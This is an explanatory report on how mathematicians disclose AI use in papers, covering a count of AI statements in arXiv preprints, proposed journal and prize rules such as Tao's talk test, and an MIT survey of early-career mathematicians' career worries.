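Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, checked how often authors were already disclosing AI use. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026), he opened all 152 new papers in classical analysis and representation theory posted on the preprint site arXiv from September 14 to 18. The papers had about 300 authors.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
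|---|---|---|
| No statement about AI | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| The authors did not use AI | 6 | 3.9% |

Three months after the Leiden group asked for a disclosure section in papers, more than half of papers (85) included no statement about AI use. Some of these presumably involved no AI, so the omission doesn't prove that authors hid anything. Another 61 papers disclosed some use. The disclosure rate among papers that used AI was therefore between 42% (61 of 146), if all 85 used it, and 100%, if none did.

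De Bie then emailed every paper's authors, asking them to add a statement or improve the one they had. He had received 33 replies when he wrote about it, some generated by AI. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers, and an arXiv editor promised to look further into the matter. The work took De Bie so long that he stopped after one week instead of two.

Disclosure was rising quickly in any case. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, published by Epoch AI, reports that only 4% did so in April. Authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution in 6% of preprints. The Leiden Declaration appeared between April and August, but the increase doesn't show that the declaration worked, because AI use was almost certainly growing too. De Bie's higher figures come from a later month and only two subjects, and he counted any mathematical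 use, including exploration and checking.

Authors disagree on what a good disclosure contains. De Bie wants them to name the models, say which section, theorem or lemma each one helped with, and report money or early access from AI companies. Some authors refused to name their model. Guo would normally have authors describe what a tool did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, without advertising the product. Readers of such a description would learn what they need to know about the division of labor, but the model's name would help anyone who wanted to repeat the work.

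### Rules for journals and prizes

Springer, one of the largest academic publishers, has decided to require AI statements and told the editorial board of De Bie's journal that the rule would cover all new submissions by the end of the year. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences to go further and require detailed disclosures. In *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026), he argues that researchers should treat disclosures as a serious part of their work instead of an extra chore.

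Disclosure rules let referees look harder at a proof that a model wrote and let readers judge who deserves credit. But an author can satisfy such a rule by writing "a model found this proof and we checked it in Lean".

Tao has proposed a stricter test, under which authors should not publish a result unless they could give a talk on it to experts. This would tie publication to understanding because the experts could ask why a lemma was needed or whether the method works elsewhere. It would also stop someone from typing a prompt and submitting whatever came back. Alpöge more or less followed the spirit of the test by withholding the written Riemann proof until he understood it, though he released the code immediately.

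A ban on publishing could hide useful truths. If a checked proof settles a conjecture, other mathematicians need to know, even if its submitter would give a bad talk. A journal could avoid this problem by listing such theorems as established and reserving full papers, and most of the credit, for people who can explain them. Requiring a talk could also be unfair to people who speak poorly or cannot travel. One graduate student or postdoc suggested that journals refuse any article without a video lecture by its author. A video would be easier to arrange than a live talk, but it would leave out the audience's questions, which are the hardest part to fake.

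The Clay Mathematics Institute has long required a delay before awarding its Millennium Prizes. Under its 2018 rules, a solution must be published, wait at least two years and gain general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute will consider an award. The delay gives specialists time to digest a proof. However, mathematicians could accept a theorem because several proof-checking kernels had checked it, so the rules do not guarantee that anyone will be able to explain the argument.

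The people who organize checks and tests have adapted faster than prize rules usually do, but in opposite directions. Buzzard's criteria for certifying the Riemann proof leave out understanding, while First Proof now scores exposition separately. Both changes affect what counts as a success, though neither decides who gets a job.

### What early-career mathematicians say

Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought that famous professors with secure jobs were dominating the debate. They first surveyed their own department and sent it an open letter, then invited graduate students and postdocs elsewhere to take part. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports 268 replies from nearly 60 institutions. About 85% came from graduate students, and most respondents were in the United States.

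| Finding | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Now less likely to continue in academic mathematics | 69.9% of 266 | Brandenberger and colleagues |
| Pay for an AI subscription themselves | 62% of 181 | Brandenberger and colleagues |

In the survey, 76.3% expected AI to make an academic post harder to get, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) also reports that over three quarters felt less motivated to do research, and that more than half of those who used AI for research did not enjoy it. About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

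These numbers cover only people who chose to answer. The students spread the survey through department mailing lists, conferences and word of mouth, so nobody knows how many people saw it without answering. The students call it an informal temperature check. Almost all the replies arrived before OpenAI's October release, and the survey closed six weeks before the Riemann proof. The 69.9% who said they were less likely to stay may not leave, so the figure is not a forecast that most young mathematicians will quit.

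Two other attempts to collect opinions have different biases. One is a poll in which people rate statements anonymously and then see how others voted, which may influence their later answers. The poll is limited to people with a journal article from the past five years, and theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician on Mastodon, pointed out that this leaves out new graduates whose first papers are still under review. The other is *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026), in which Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol asks for public, written answers. He also wants to know people's positions in the profession, to see how their circumstances shape their views. Public answers can be more thoughtful, but someone looking for a job may be less frank.

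The written comments in the MIT survey show more about how rewards affect people than the percentages do. One respondent feared that employers would soon expect dozens of papers "cranked out by people that don't fully understand them". Another thought that mathematicians' work was shifting from solving problems to explaining them, and that specializing in teaching might offer better job security. A third worried that hiring would favor whoever could afford the best models if committees kept their old criteria.

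These are expectations about hiring, not records of what committees have done. But one respondent had already written a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI, and called them "good for my CV, but I am not proud of them".
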